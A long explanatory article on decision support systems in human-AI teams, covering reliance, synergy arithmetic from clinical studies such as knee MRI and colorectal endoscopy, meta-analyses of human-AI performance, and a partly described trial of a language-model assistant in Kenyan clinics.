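# Decision support systems in human-AI teams: roles, interface design and shared responsibility

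## What does a decision support system do when a person makes the decision?

A decision support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. A radiologist may read a scan alongside a computer's estimate of the chance that it shows a tumour. A judge setting bail may see a score for the risk that the defendant will fail to return to court, and a loan officer may see a credit rating. The software supplies a prediction, recommendation or analysis, which the decider can accept, change or ignore.

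In automated decision-making, the software's output takes effect by itself. *Artificial Intelligence and the Implementation Challenge*, a 2019 article on machine learning in health care, uses two examples to distinguish this from decision support. An algorithm that predicts how a patient would fare in an operation is decision support, because someone still has to decide whether to operate. A program that turns a doctor's dictation into a finished note in the patient's record is automation, because it both produces the output and carries out the action.

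There is a middle case. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, an article of 2024 on European data protection law, starts from an assisting system that classifies a photograph of a skin lesion as benign or malignant. The doctor looks at the photograph and at the classification, then makes the diagnosis. A partly automated system would make the diagnosis itself and ask for human input only in certain cases. On paper the two are easy to tell apart. In a clinic, a doctor with forty photographs to clear before lunch may confirm every classification without opening the pictures, and the software is then deciding in all but name. (What counts as an automated decision in law is a separate matter, and a contested one.)

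### Four stages, followed through one case

Early writers on automation ranked machines on a single scale from full human control to full automation. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed four stages at which a machine can take over work: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A system can do nearly everything at one stage and nothing at the next, which a single scale cannot show.

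*AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a 2026 review, applies the four stages to a routine hospital check. When a patient arrives, someone has to check that the drugs the hospital is about to give match the drugs the patient actually takes. In an invented but ordinary case, a 74-year-old woman comes in with pneumonia, and the admitting doctor copies warfarin, a blood thinner, from her family doctor's list into the hospital's orders.

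At the first stage, software merges her medicines from the family doctor's record, the pharmacy's dispensing record and an old discharge letter into what pharmacists call the best possible medication history. At the second stage, it compares that history with the new orders and finds a discrepancy. For four months the pharmacy has dispensed apixaban, a newer blood thinner that replaces warfarin, and nobody should take the two together. At the third stage, it recommends striking the warfarin and continuing the apixaban at a dose that suits her age and kidney function. The fourth stage is action, in which a person or a system changes the order, updates the list, tells the ward and the family doctor, and explains the change to the patient. The review places this stage outside the core of the task.

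A decision support system may cover the first three stages, and where it stops changes the kind of mental work the doctor has to do. If it stops after the second, the doctor sees two records that disagree and has to work out an answer. If it goes on to the third, the doctor sees an answer and has to judge whether to accept it.

Suppose the doctor asks the patient, and she says she stopped taking the apixaban two weeks ago because of nosebleeds. None of the three records includes this. The recommendation follows correctly from the data, but it would restart a drug that made her bleed without anyone having looked into why. The doctor found out about the nosebleeds, which the software alone would have missed, but might well have let the warfarin order through without the software.

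### What the system can contribute, and what the person can

A system's most familiar contribution is a prediction, such as this patient's chance of a serious bleed within a year on each drug. It can also retrieve evidence (the guideline for people over 70 with weak kidneys, or a record of what the ward did in similar cases) and suggest options the doctor had not considered, perhaps a lower dose or a third drug. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) adds criticism to the list. Designers can set up a language model as a devil's advocate that points out hidden assumptions or conflicts between a choice and a stated goal. Software is also consistent, which may be its most valuable contribution in a hospital. It runs the same check on every patient at any hour, while people become less vigilant as they tire.

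The person has information that the system lacks, such as the nosebleeds. The person also brings values. Stopping a blood thinner lowers the risk of bleeding but raises the risk of a stroke, and data cannot settle how much of one risk this patient should accept to avoid the other. Finally, the doctor has the authority to sign the prescription and can be held accountable for it, whereas software, according to Gonzalez and colleagues, cannot bear responsibility. They conclude that people should set the goals and approve consequential decisions.

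People's advantage in information can shrink. Once a nurse types the nosebleeds into the record, the software has that information too. Their authority is a matter of law and morals, so a system does not acquire it by becoming more accurate. Gonzalez and colleagues' division of labour is a framework assembled from other people's research, and they say that much of the evidence behind it comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and early prototypes.

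### From parole tables to language models

The idea that a formula might advise or outperform an expert is older than the computer. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to predict which prisoners would reoffend after release. As Recht (2025) recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Burgess chose 21 factors, including age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, scored each 0 or 1, and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 factors in their favour reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

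Burgess then compared his count with the judgement of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. The two psychiatrists' predictions that a man would keep his parole were correct 85 and 80 percent of the time, and their predictions that he would break it were correct 30 and 51 percent of the time. With a cutoff of ten factors, the count was correct for 86 percent of the men expected to keep their parole and 51 percent of those expected to break it. It also produced a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

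Paul Meehl, a psychologist at Minnesota, collected this study and about a dozen others in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He asked whether a clinician weighing the case in his head or a rule built on past frequencies better predicts which of a few possible outcomes will occur, when both have the same data. The rule was seldom worse and often better. Recht reports two later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and both found a similar pattern. In the first, by Grove and colleagues in 2000, mechanical rules beat clinicians by roughly five percentage points or more in 46 percent of 136 comparisons, the two were about level in 48 percent, and clinicians were clearly ahead in under 6 percent. In the second, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, 52 percent of 48 comparisons favoured the statistical method and 10 percent favoured the clinician. The claim that statistics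 never does worse, which Recht attributes to Meehl, is therefore a little too strong for individual studies, but it has held for the studies as a whole for seventy years.

Why should a crude sum do so well against a trained mind? Recht argues that the result follows almost from the way the contest is scored. Put together all the people whose recorded data are identical, and let q be the share of them for whom the event happens. A forecaster who has only those data must give them all the same forecast, p. If S(p, 1) is the penalty when the event happens and S(p, 0) the penalty when it does not, the average penalty in the group is

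q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0).

That expression contains nothing about any single person, so the best forecast depends only on q and the scoring rule. With the Brier score, which is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, the best forecast p equals q. A table of past frequencies estimates q directly, so as long as the future resembles the past, a clinician with the same data can at most match the table.

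Meehl recognized that a clinician might still outperform a statistical table when they know something it leaves out. In his now-standard example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg would correctly lower the forecast to nearly zero, while the table's forecast would stay at 90 percent.

Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice such things, but replied that somebody should then count how often their exceptions turn out to be real. That is why his book ends with the words "always the actuary will have the final word." The count matters under the Brier score. On a Friday when the leg really is broken, moving the forecast from 0.9 to 0 lowers the penalty by 0.81. On an ordinary Friday, when Glotz still has his 90 percent chance of going, the same move raises it by 0.81 on average. A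 clinician who departs from the table in this way therefore improves the forecasts only if more than half of the exceptions are real.

Many clinicians took Meehl's comparison as a call to abolish them, which he denied for the rest of his career. He thought their skill was indispensable for open-ended questions, and often for turning what they observed into data. His comparison gave both sides the same information. A doctor who has talked to the patient and a program that works from her file have different information, and much of the case for decision support rests on that difference.

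The term "decision support system" came from management research, where decision support became its own field in the mid-1970s. The users were managers with problems that nobody could fully specify in advance. A typical system joined a database to a model of the business and let the manager query both on screen without programming. In 1987, for instance, Texas Instruments completed a system that helped United Airlines' ground staff assign aircraft to gates, first at Chicago and Denver. These systems did the calculations managers asked for and were not used to test managers against a formula.

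In medicine, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s, using several hundred if-then rules drawn from specialists in infectious disease. The doctor answered questions about the patient, and MYCIN applied the rules to recommend antibiotics. The doctor could also call up the rules behind the advice. MYCIN never entered routine care. A statistical program for diagnosing abdominal pain, used at Leeds from 1971, was reportedly right in 91.8 percent of cases, against 79.6 percent for the clinicians, but programs of that sort did not spread far either. One obstacle was that the doctor had to leave the patient's record, go to a separate program and type everything in again. Once hospitals built the advice into the electronic record, clinicians got so many warnings that they stopped reading them.

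Machine-learned risk scores use Burgess's method with far more data. An algorithm uses thousands of past records to work out how much weight to give each factor, and the screen shows the resulting score, such as a 12 percent risk of readmission. Like every frequency table, these scores become less accurate as populations change. Technology companies constantly retrain their models for this reason, but Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they lose their accuracy within years.

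Large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that reply in ordinary sentences, let people discuss a decision with the system. A doctor can describe the woman with pneumonia, ask what else could explain the nosebleeds, object to the answer and get a revised one. Meehl studied multiple-choice questions, which are much narrower than such exchanges, so his evidence does not automatically apply to them. The models can also present invented or outdated information with confidence, as Gonzalez and colleagues warn, so the person has to check the answers.

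### Terms for how the pair performs

A person and a system achieve *augmentation* when they do better together than the person would alone. They achieve *synergy*, which many papers call complementarity, when they do better together than either would alone. Suppose a doctor gets 80 of 100 diagnoses right and the system gets 85. If the doctor gets 83 right with the system's help, there is augmentation but no synergy, and the hospital would get more diagnoses right by using the system's answers unchanged. If the doctor gets 90 right with the system's help, there is also synergy. Synergy requires more than both the person and the system being good at the job.

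The remaining terms describe how the person treats the advice. *Reliance* means following the advice, regardless of how the person feels about the system. A doctor who distrusts the software but cancels the warfarin because of its alert has still relied on it. *Overreliance* is following wrong advice, as when the software calculates a dose from an outdated kidney test and the doctor prescribes it. *Underreliance* is rejecting correct advice, as when the doctor dismisses the warfarin alert as a nuisance. *Appropriate reliance* is following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, as when the doctor cancels the warfarin and corrects the dose. An *override* is any final decision that goes against the advice, whether the decision is good or bad.

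A high acceptance rate is therefore not very informative by itself. A doctor who accepts every recommendation from a system that is right 85 times in 100 never underrelies on it, but overrelies on it in the 15 cases where it is wrong.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. A pharmacist who stops opening the dispensing record because the software's summary has always been correct shows this bias even before the software gives any wrong advice. Automation bias often leads to overreliance, but overreliance can also occur without it. For example, a doctor may check a wrong recommendation carefully, find it convincing and follow it, in which case telling her to check more carefully would not have helped.

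## How can a person and a system together be more accurate than either alone?

Suppose again that a doctor gets 80 of 100 diagnoses right and a system gets 85 right. To reach 90 by choosing between their answers, the doctor must be right about some of the patients the system gets wrong. If they are both wrong about only five patients, at least one is right about the other 95, and a doctor who always chose the right answer when they disagreed would get all 95. If the doctor is also wrong about all 15 patients the system gets wrong, at least one is right about only 85, so choosing between their answers cannot be more accurate than using the system alone. Their accuracy together depends on how much their mistakes overlap and how well the doctor chooses when they disagree.

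In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) record whether the person's first judgement, the system's advice and the final decision were each right on a yes-or-no question. Coding these three results in order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, gives eight reliance patterns. The table lists them with the counts from two medical studies.

| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
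|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both wrong, final decision wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Both wrong, final decision right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | Person wrong, rejects right advice | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | Person wrong, accepts right advice | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | Person right, accepts wrong advice | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | Person right, rejects wrong advice | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | Both right, final decision wrong | 11 | 173 |
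| 111 | Both right, final decision right | 947 | 6,464 |

Pattern 010 is underreliance and 100 is overreliance. Patterns 001 and 110 are odder because, on a yes-or-no question, they occur only when the person drops an answer that the system also gave. That answer is wrong in 001 and right in 110. Many teams never drop a shared answer, and a designer can rule it out by asking for a second decision only when the person and the system disagree.

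### The two correction conditions

Campagner and colleagues define two conditions on how the person settles disagreements:

- Human Correction: Pr(101) > Pr(010). When the person holds out against the system, the person is right more often than wrong.
- Algorithmic Correction: Pr(011) > Pr(100). When the person gives way to the system, the system is right more often than wrong.

Human Correction is Meehl's broken-leg test again, with the person's overrides as the exceptions.

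The link to synergy takes a few lines of subtraction. The team is right in the patterns that end in 1, and the system is right in those with 1 in the middle:

team = Pr(001) + Pr(011) + Pr(101) + Pr(111)

system = Pr(010) + Pr(011) + Pr(110) + Pr(111)

Two terms cancel, which leaves

team − system = [Pr(101) − Pr(010)] − [Pr(110) − Pr(001)].

The person is right in the patterns that begin with 1, so the same subtraction gives

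team − person = [Pr(011) − Pr(100)] − [Pr(110) − Pr(001)].

Suppose the final decision always matches the answer of the person and the system when they agree. Then 110 and 001 never occur, so the last bracket in each line is zero. The team beats the system exactly when Pr(101) exceeds Pr(010), and beats the person exactly when Pr(011) exceeds Pr(100). Synergy means beating both, so it occurs exactly when both conditions hold.

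When the person and the system differ in accuracy, a team that beats the more accurate one also beats the other, so only one condition needs checking. That condition is Human Correction (whether the team beats the system) if the system is more accurate, and Algorithmic Correction (whether the team beats the person) if the person is.

Neither condition is quite the same as relying on the system appropriately. Suppose a person and a system disagree in 80 cases, and the system is right in 60 of them and the person in 20. The person accepts the system's advice in 35 of the 60 cases where it is right and rejects it in 15 of the 20 where it is wrong, so she does the right thing more often than not in both groups. But she decides only 50 cases correctly, fewer than the 60 she would have got right by always following the system, because she overrides it wrongly 25 times and rightly only 15 times.

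### Where the knee radiologists lost their accuracy

The MRI counts come from an experiment in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023). Twelve Italian radiologists judged whether knee scans showed an abnormality. In the human-first half, they entered a diagnosis, then saw the system's advice and could keep or change their answer. The system was simulated, and the experimenters had set it to be right in 80 percent of cases.

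Across the 1,548 decisions in Campagner and colleagues' table, the radiologists' first judgement was right 1,181 times (76 percent), the system's advice 1,242 times (80 percent) and the final decision 1,196 times (77 percent). The final decisions showed augmentation, because they were about one percentage point more accurate than the first judgements, but no synergy, because always following the system's advice would have been more accurate still.

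Yet in 1,465 cases (94.6 percent), at least one of the radiologist and the system had the right answer. The final decision was still wrong in 270 of those cases. The radiologists rejected correct advice in 238 and accepted wrong advice in 21. In the other 11, they abandoned a correct answer that matched the system's.

Algorithmic Correction held, by 46 to 21, but Human Correction failed, by 202 to 238, because only 46 percent of the overrides that kept the radiologist's first answer were right. The formula gives (202 − 238) − (11 − 1) = −46, exactly the team's shortfall against the system. If the radiologists had accepted 47 of the 238 correct recommendations they rejected, about a fifth, the team would have achieved synergy. They settled 248 of their 507 disagreements with the system correctly, slightly fewer than the 254 or so expected from coin tosses.

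There is some doubt about these figures. Twelve readers with 120 human-first cases each would make 1,440 decisions, 108 fewer than the later table contains. The original paper also reported that the human-first readers were 84 to 85 percent accurate when the advice came without an explanation and 73 to 80 percent accurate when it came with one, and it claimed that the team had beaten both the radiologists and the system. Those figures average about 81 percent over all twelve readers and both kinds of advice, slightly above the system's 80. The direction of the main error is less in doubt, because Cabitza and colleagues also found that the radiologists under-relied on the advice, with or without explanations.

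### How the endoscopists did better

Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, tested a real AI device. They showed 21 endoscopists 504 video clips from colonoscopies, each with one lesion, and asked whether it was an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The correct answer came from laboratory examination of the tissue. By Campagner and colleagues' count, the endoscopists alone were right 77 percent of the time, the device alone 73 percent and the two together 80 percent.

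Either the endoscopist or the device was right in only 87 percent of cases, a lower share than in the knee study. But these endoscopists settled 69 percent of their disagreements with the device correctly, compared with 49 percent for the radiologists. When they were wrong and the device was right, they reached the right answer 77 percent of the time, while the radiologists did so 16 percent of the time. This openness to advice also led to more overreliance. When they were right and the device was wrong, they gave up the right answer 36 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the radiologists. They accepted wrong advice about twice as often as they rejected right advice (540 times against 251), but the team was still more accurate than either the endoscopists or the device alone.

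When the endoscopists disagreed with the device, their decision to switch to its answer depended more on how confident it seemed than on their own confidence. Reverberi and colleagues asked them to rate both. The device did not explain its diagnoses, but its label could change from frame to frame, and the endoscopists took a steady label as a sign of high confidence and a flickering or missing one as a sign of low confidence. Their ratings of the device's confidence were a good guide to its accuracy. It was right 91 percent of the time when they rated its confidence very high and 67 percent when they rated it very low. After disagreeing with the device, they switched to its answer 89 percent of the time at the top rating and 28 percent at the bottom. Even those who had been very sure of their first diagnosis switched 60 percent of the time.

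The experiment's design makes the synergy less certain than it looks. Endoscopists made their first and final judgements in separate viewings at least two weeks apart, with the system's advice on screen throughout the second. They could therefore have changed their minds just because they were looking again, which may explain many of the 245 cases in which the first judgement and the advice were both wrong but the final decision was right.

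The scoring also affects the comparison. The 73 percent for the device counts every output that an endoscopist read as "uncertain", or did not notice, as a mistake. There were about 1,500 of these among 10,584 readings. When the device gave a recognizable answer, it was 84.9 percent accurate. Replacing each missing answer with a coin toss would have brought the device to about 80.0 percent over all the cases, compared with 80.2 percent for the team. Counting missing answers as mistakes is fair if the alternative is a device working alone with nobody to turn to, but it favors the team as a measure of how much the endoscopists added to the device's knowledge.

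### Is there a dominance trap?

Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical datasets and found synergy in three. The last column of the table below gives the share of cases in which the person kept their own answer despite different advice from the system and was right.

| Study | Person | System | Team | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Person right when holding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
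| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 238 | 21 | 46% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 102 | 12 | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 649 | 75 | 39% |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 350 | 61 | 49% |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 9 | 5 | 83% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 345 | 141 | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 251 | 540 | 79% |

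The system was more accurate than the doctors in all four failures and slightly less accurate in all three successes. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They think a strong system makes doctors less willing to correct it, so its mistakes go uncorrected.

In the four failed studies, Human Correction failed because doctors rejected the system's advice too often, not because they stopped correcting it. Doctors who started with the right answer kept it against wrong advice in 85 to 91 percent of cases, but those who started with a wrong answer also kept it against right advice in 59 to 84 percent. They caught most of the system's errors but saw even more where there were none. Underreliance outweighed overreliance in all four studies, by a factor of nearly six in the small-bowel study and eleven in the knee study.

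A stronger system makes synergy harder, and simple arithmetic can explain this without assuming that people become less vigilant. The more accurate the system is relative to the person, the more disagreements there are in which it alone is right, and the larger the share of those the person must concede for the team to beat the system. In the knee study, where radiologists correctly overrode the system 202 times, they needed to accept more than 29 percent of the right advice they had initially disagreed with. They accepted 16 percent. In the bleeding study, the gap in accuracy between doctors and system was wider, which raised the threshold to 60 percent. Those doctors were much more willing to change their minds than the radiologists, accepting 37 percent, but they fell further short of their threshold.

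The experiments may also have encouraged underreliance. Campagner and colleagues class all seven as human-first, and the method needs a design of this kind because its first digit records an unaided judgement. A doctor who has just committed to an answer may be slower to give it up. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) describes human-first working as deliberate friction, meant to prevent mindless reliance. The colorectal study left two weeks between the unaided and aided viewings, so its participants were under the least pressure to stick to their first answer. It is also the only one of the seven in which overreliance was the more common error.

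Five of the seven studies, including all four failures, used simulated systems. The X-ray and colorectal studies used real ones, and both found synergy. Two studies are weak evidence, especially since the X-ray table covers only 288 decisions. Still, a real system may show signs of uncertainty that a simulated one lacks, and without them a doctor has little basis for judgment beyond her own opinion.

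Some outside evidence supports underreliance as the main problem. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, summarizes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a randomized study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The system outperformed most of them, but its advice did not improve their performance on average, which his team attributed to the radiologists giving the advice too little weight. A dominance trap could still exist among doctors who have used an accurate system for years, although none appears in these seven datasets.

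### Why no simple rule can guarantee a gain

If doctors settle disagreements with the system badly, the hospital could use a formula instead. It could average the doctor's probability and the system's, or follow whichever is further from 50 percent. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no such rule is safe in general.

They assume that every agent, human or machine, is perfectly calibrated, so that among the cases to which it gives 70 percent, 70 percent turn out positive. A rule takes these probabilities and returns a yes or a no, always the same one for the same probabilities. They call a rule reliable if, whatever the mix of cases, it is never less accurate than the *least* accurate agent. This is a very low bar, well below synergy. The theorem states that any rule that clears it must always follow the same agent, except where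 another agent is completely certain, at 0 or 100 percent. (Ties at exactly 50 percent can go either way, as long as they always go the same way.)

An invented ward of 34 patients, built on the pattern of their proof, shows what goes wrong.

| Patients | Doctor's probability of disease | System's probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sick | 60% | 20% |
| 2 healthy | 60% | 0% |
| 12 healthy | 0% | 20% |
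| 3 sick | 20% | 60% |
| 2 healthy | 0% | 60% |
| 12 healthy | 20% | 0% |

The doctor and the system are both calibrated. The doctor gives five patients a 60 percent chance of being sick, and three of them are. The doctor gives another fifteen a 20 percent chance, and three of them are sick. The same holds for the system. If each calls a patient sick above 50 percent, each misses three sick patients and raises two false alarms, so each is right about 29 of 34 patients.

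Averaging the two estimates gives each of the six sick patients a 40 percent chance of being sick, so the team calls them all healthy and gets 28 cases right. Following the more confident judge does equally badly, because 20 percent is further from 50 than 60 percent is. Both rules look sensible and both judges are well calibrated, but the team is less accurate than either judge alone.

A probability that is calibrated on its own may not be calibrated once the other probability is known. One in five of the patients to whom the doctor gives 20 percent is sick, but among those to whom the system also gives 60 percent, all are sick. Someone with records of both probabilities and the outcomes would notice this and could diagnose all 34 patients correctly. Peng and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing a gain requires knowing how the two judgements are related, which calibration alone does not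 show. Deferral rules, which let the system decide some cases and pass the others to a person, can be trained on such records.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that averaging usually fails. Averaging does meet the theorem's standard if the score is squared error instead of the number of right answers. Campagner and colleagues cite the theorem as showing that synergy is generally impossible for rules that depend only on the agents' accuracy. This description is too narrow, because the theorem also covers rules that use a new probability for every case, which is far more information than overall accuracy. It is also too strong, because the theorem rules out only a guarantee of synergy. A team may well achieve synergy with such a rule on a particular ward.

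The exception for certainty suggests a modest way of working together, in which one agent makes the decisions and the other steps in only to correct obvious errors. Someone who has seen Professor Glotz's broken leg can safely overrule the table, whatever it predicts. Being 95 percent sure does not guarantee that overruling is safe, because that figure may be far too high in the cases where the other agent disagrees.

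### Shared mistakes and shared information

Independent mistakes can also make a team more accurate, but with only two members, independence is not enough. If three people are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 89.6 percent of the time. A doctor and a system with the same accuracy and independent errors disagree in 32 percent of cases, and in those cases each is equally likely to be right. Without more information, the doctor can only guess between them, and the pair's accuracy stays at 80 percent.

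Even with a good clue to which of the two is right, the pair's accuracy is limited by how many mistakes they share. In the knee study, the radiologists and the simulated system were both wrong in 83 cases, compared with about 73 expected if their mistakes were independent. The endoscopists and their device were both wrong in 1,371 cases, roughly twice the 663 expected. If their mistakes had been independent, at least one of them would have been right in about 94 percent of cases instead of 87. Part of the excess in shared mistakes may come from the scoring, if the device tended to abstain on lesions that the endoscopists also found hard.

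A person and a system tend to make the same mistakes when they work from the same information. If a doctor and a program both rely on an outdated kidney test, they will probably choose the same wrong dose, and because they agree, nothing prompts a second check. More training on the same records might improve the program without helping the pair, if it only improves the program on cases the doctor already gets right. By contrast, the doctor who had heard about the nosebleeds had a good reason to disagree with the program about restarting the apixaban.

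## Do people decide better with decision support?

Campagner and colleagues found synergy in three of seven clinical datasets, but seven datasets are too few to tell what usually happens. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. The experiments came from 74 papers, selected from 5,126 and published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments had several conditions, so the meta-analysis includes 370 separate results (effect sizes). The participants included doctors, students and online workers paid by the task.

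The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error or the quality of a text, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. A small correction offsets the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the difference. If doctors average 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, and doctors with a system average 76.4, g is 0.64. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor with the system does better than 74 percent of the doctors without it.

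The effect size g measures a difference in standard deviations, so readers cannot tell from g alone how many more diagnoses are right. On a test where doctors' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a g of 0.64 is a gain of 1.3 points.

People working with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better, by 0.23. On average, the experiments showed augmentation without synergy, as with the knee radiologists.

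In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published *AutoAnalysis*, a successor to their 2024 review. *AutoAnalysis* describes a set of AI agents that search for papers, screen the abstracts, read the full texts and copy out the statistics, then repeat the process as new studies appear. The agents accept only experiments with generative AI, which produces content such as text or images on request. Most systems in the 2024 review were of other kinds, and the two collections hardly overlap. The agents also accept experiments that never tested the AI alone, which the earlier review excluded.

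| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Effect sizes with an AI-alone baseline | 370 | 171 |
| Team compared with person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals, which show how much each average could vary by chance. Generative AI shows the same pattern as the older systems. The loss against the better of the two looks larger in 2026, but the intervals overlap enough that the difference may be due to chance.

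### It matters who was better alone

In the 2024 data, the team's performance depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The team beat both by 0.46 when the person was better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 90 percent.

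Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports them, assuming that the person's and the AI's mistakes were independent and that people always kept an answer the AI shared. On about 48 of 100 hotel reviews, only one of the two would be right, and on 33 of those it would be the AI. Always siding with the AI would get 69 percent of the 48 right, but participants got only about 60 percent. On about 36 of 100 bird pictures, only one of the two would be right, and on 22 of those it would be the person. Always trusting oneself would get 61 percent of the 36 right, but participants got about 86 percent. Always siding with the more accurate of the two would score slightly higher on the hotel reviews, but that does not explain most of the difference in how participants did relative to that strategy. Someone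 who does little better than guessing at hotel reviews has little basis for telling good advice from bad.

A stronger AI still helps people more. When the AI alone did better than people alone, people gained 0.74 by working with it, compared with 0.46 when people alone did better. A hospital that cannot let software decide therefore has reason to want the more accurate system, even if its doctors don't make full use of that accuracy.

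Vaccaro and colleagues found only half of this pattern in the 2026 data. People with AI again beat people without it by a wide margin where the AI alone was stronger, but where the person alone was stronger, there was no such margin and so no overall synergy. The gain of 0.46 in the older experiments therefore has no clear equivalent with generative AI.

The kind of task also matters. About 85 percent of the 2024 results came from decisions between fixed options, where the teams did worse than their better member by 0.27. On tasks where people created something, such as text or images, the teams did better by 0.19, but with only 34 results this gain may be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues think that creative work lets a person supply the idea and hand the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer and the person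 then chose, which is how decision support usually works. Confidence displays and explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 results, but in the 2026 results explanations and a division of labour were both associated with larger gains.

### How far to trust the averages

The experiments' results vary far more than chance would explain. Real differences between experiments accounted for an estimated 98 percent of the variation in synergy in the 2024 review and 94 percent in the 2026 review. An average of −0.23 is therefore consistent with many teams achieving synergy and many others doing much worse, so a hospital cannot predict its own result from either review.

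The larger collection also has limited evidence on synergy, because only 171 of its 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, include a test of the AI alone. For the other nine-tenths, nobody can tell whether people would have done better by handing the task to the AI. Those 54 experiments may also have used unusual tasks. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight experiments with outlying results, the loss shrank from 0.35 to 0.20 but was still clearly different from zero. The benchmark is also slightly biased against the team, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be one that chance has raised.

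The average gain for augmentation may be too high. Smaller experiments in the 2026 collection reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results are never published. A standard correction added no missing studies, but Vaccaro and colleagues do not think this rules out the problem. Their average of 0.53 also combines gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality, so it does not measure only better decisions.

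The automated reading of the papers could also have introduced errors. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from a different developer re-examine 30 papers at each stage. That model agreed with 90 percent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 percent of those on full papers, where the disagreements came from texts it could not open. It found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. Even with no errors in 30 papers, roughly one paper in ten could still contain an error, and two models can misread the same paper in the same way. The best reassurance is that the 2024 review, which people did by hand, also found that human-AI teams on average did better than the person alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

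### Do clinicians do any better?

Average results from students and online workers may be a poor guide to how doctors perform. In 2025, Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI and found, according to Strong, Rogers and colleagues' *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that full complementarity is uncommon. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* similarly reports that complementarity arises less often than expected. In the Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta writes that, in what appears to be the same analysis, clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, and fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI.

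Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, likewise report that clinicians working with a language model did not always outperform the model alone in studies that tested both. The models improved the quality of clinical notes, but factual error rates stayed high, at about 26 to 36 percent, which undercut the improvement. Wang and colleagues call the evidence as a whole preliminary.

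Studies of this kind rarely track patient outcomes. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies of people and AI working together in health care, and 121 of them reported favourable results. But 54 of the 140 did not compare people with and without the AI. Among the 67 diagnostic studies that did, only 36 also reported the AI's performance alone. Of the 26 studies on treatment decisions, four measured success by patient outcomes.

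### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that followed patients at 16 clinics of Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. Patients there see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to consult. The researchers assigned 52 officers to use the clinics' electronic record with an assistant called AI Consult, and 51 to use the record without it.

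The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. It checked the officer's notes during the visit and showed its advice with a green signal for no issues, yellow for minor issues or red for a critical concern. Officers did not have to ask it anything and were free to ignore it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

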